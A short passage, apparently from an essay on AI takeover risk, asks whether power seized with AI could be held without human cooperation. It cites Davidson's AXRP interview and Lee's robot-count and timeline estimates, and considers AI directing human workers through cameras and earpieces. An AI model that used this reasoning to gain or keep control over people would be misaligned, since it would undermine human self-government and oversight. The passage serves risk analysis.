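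Holding power could take far more machines than seizing it. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it returned power to a more democratic government, because it could not run the country without other people's cooperation. He thinks AI might eventually replace those people. Replacing them would mean automating much of the economy, so Lee's figures of 100 million to a billion robots and 10 to 20 years would become more relevant. AI might shorten that time by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything humans can, but he doubts that people would tolerate it.
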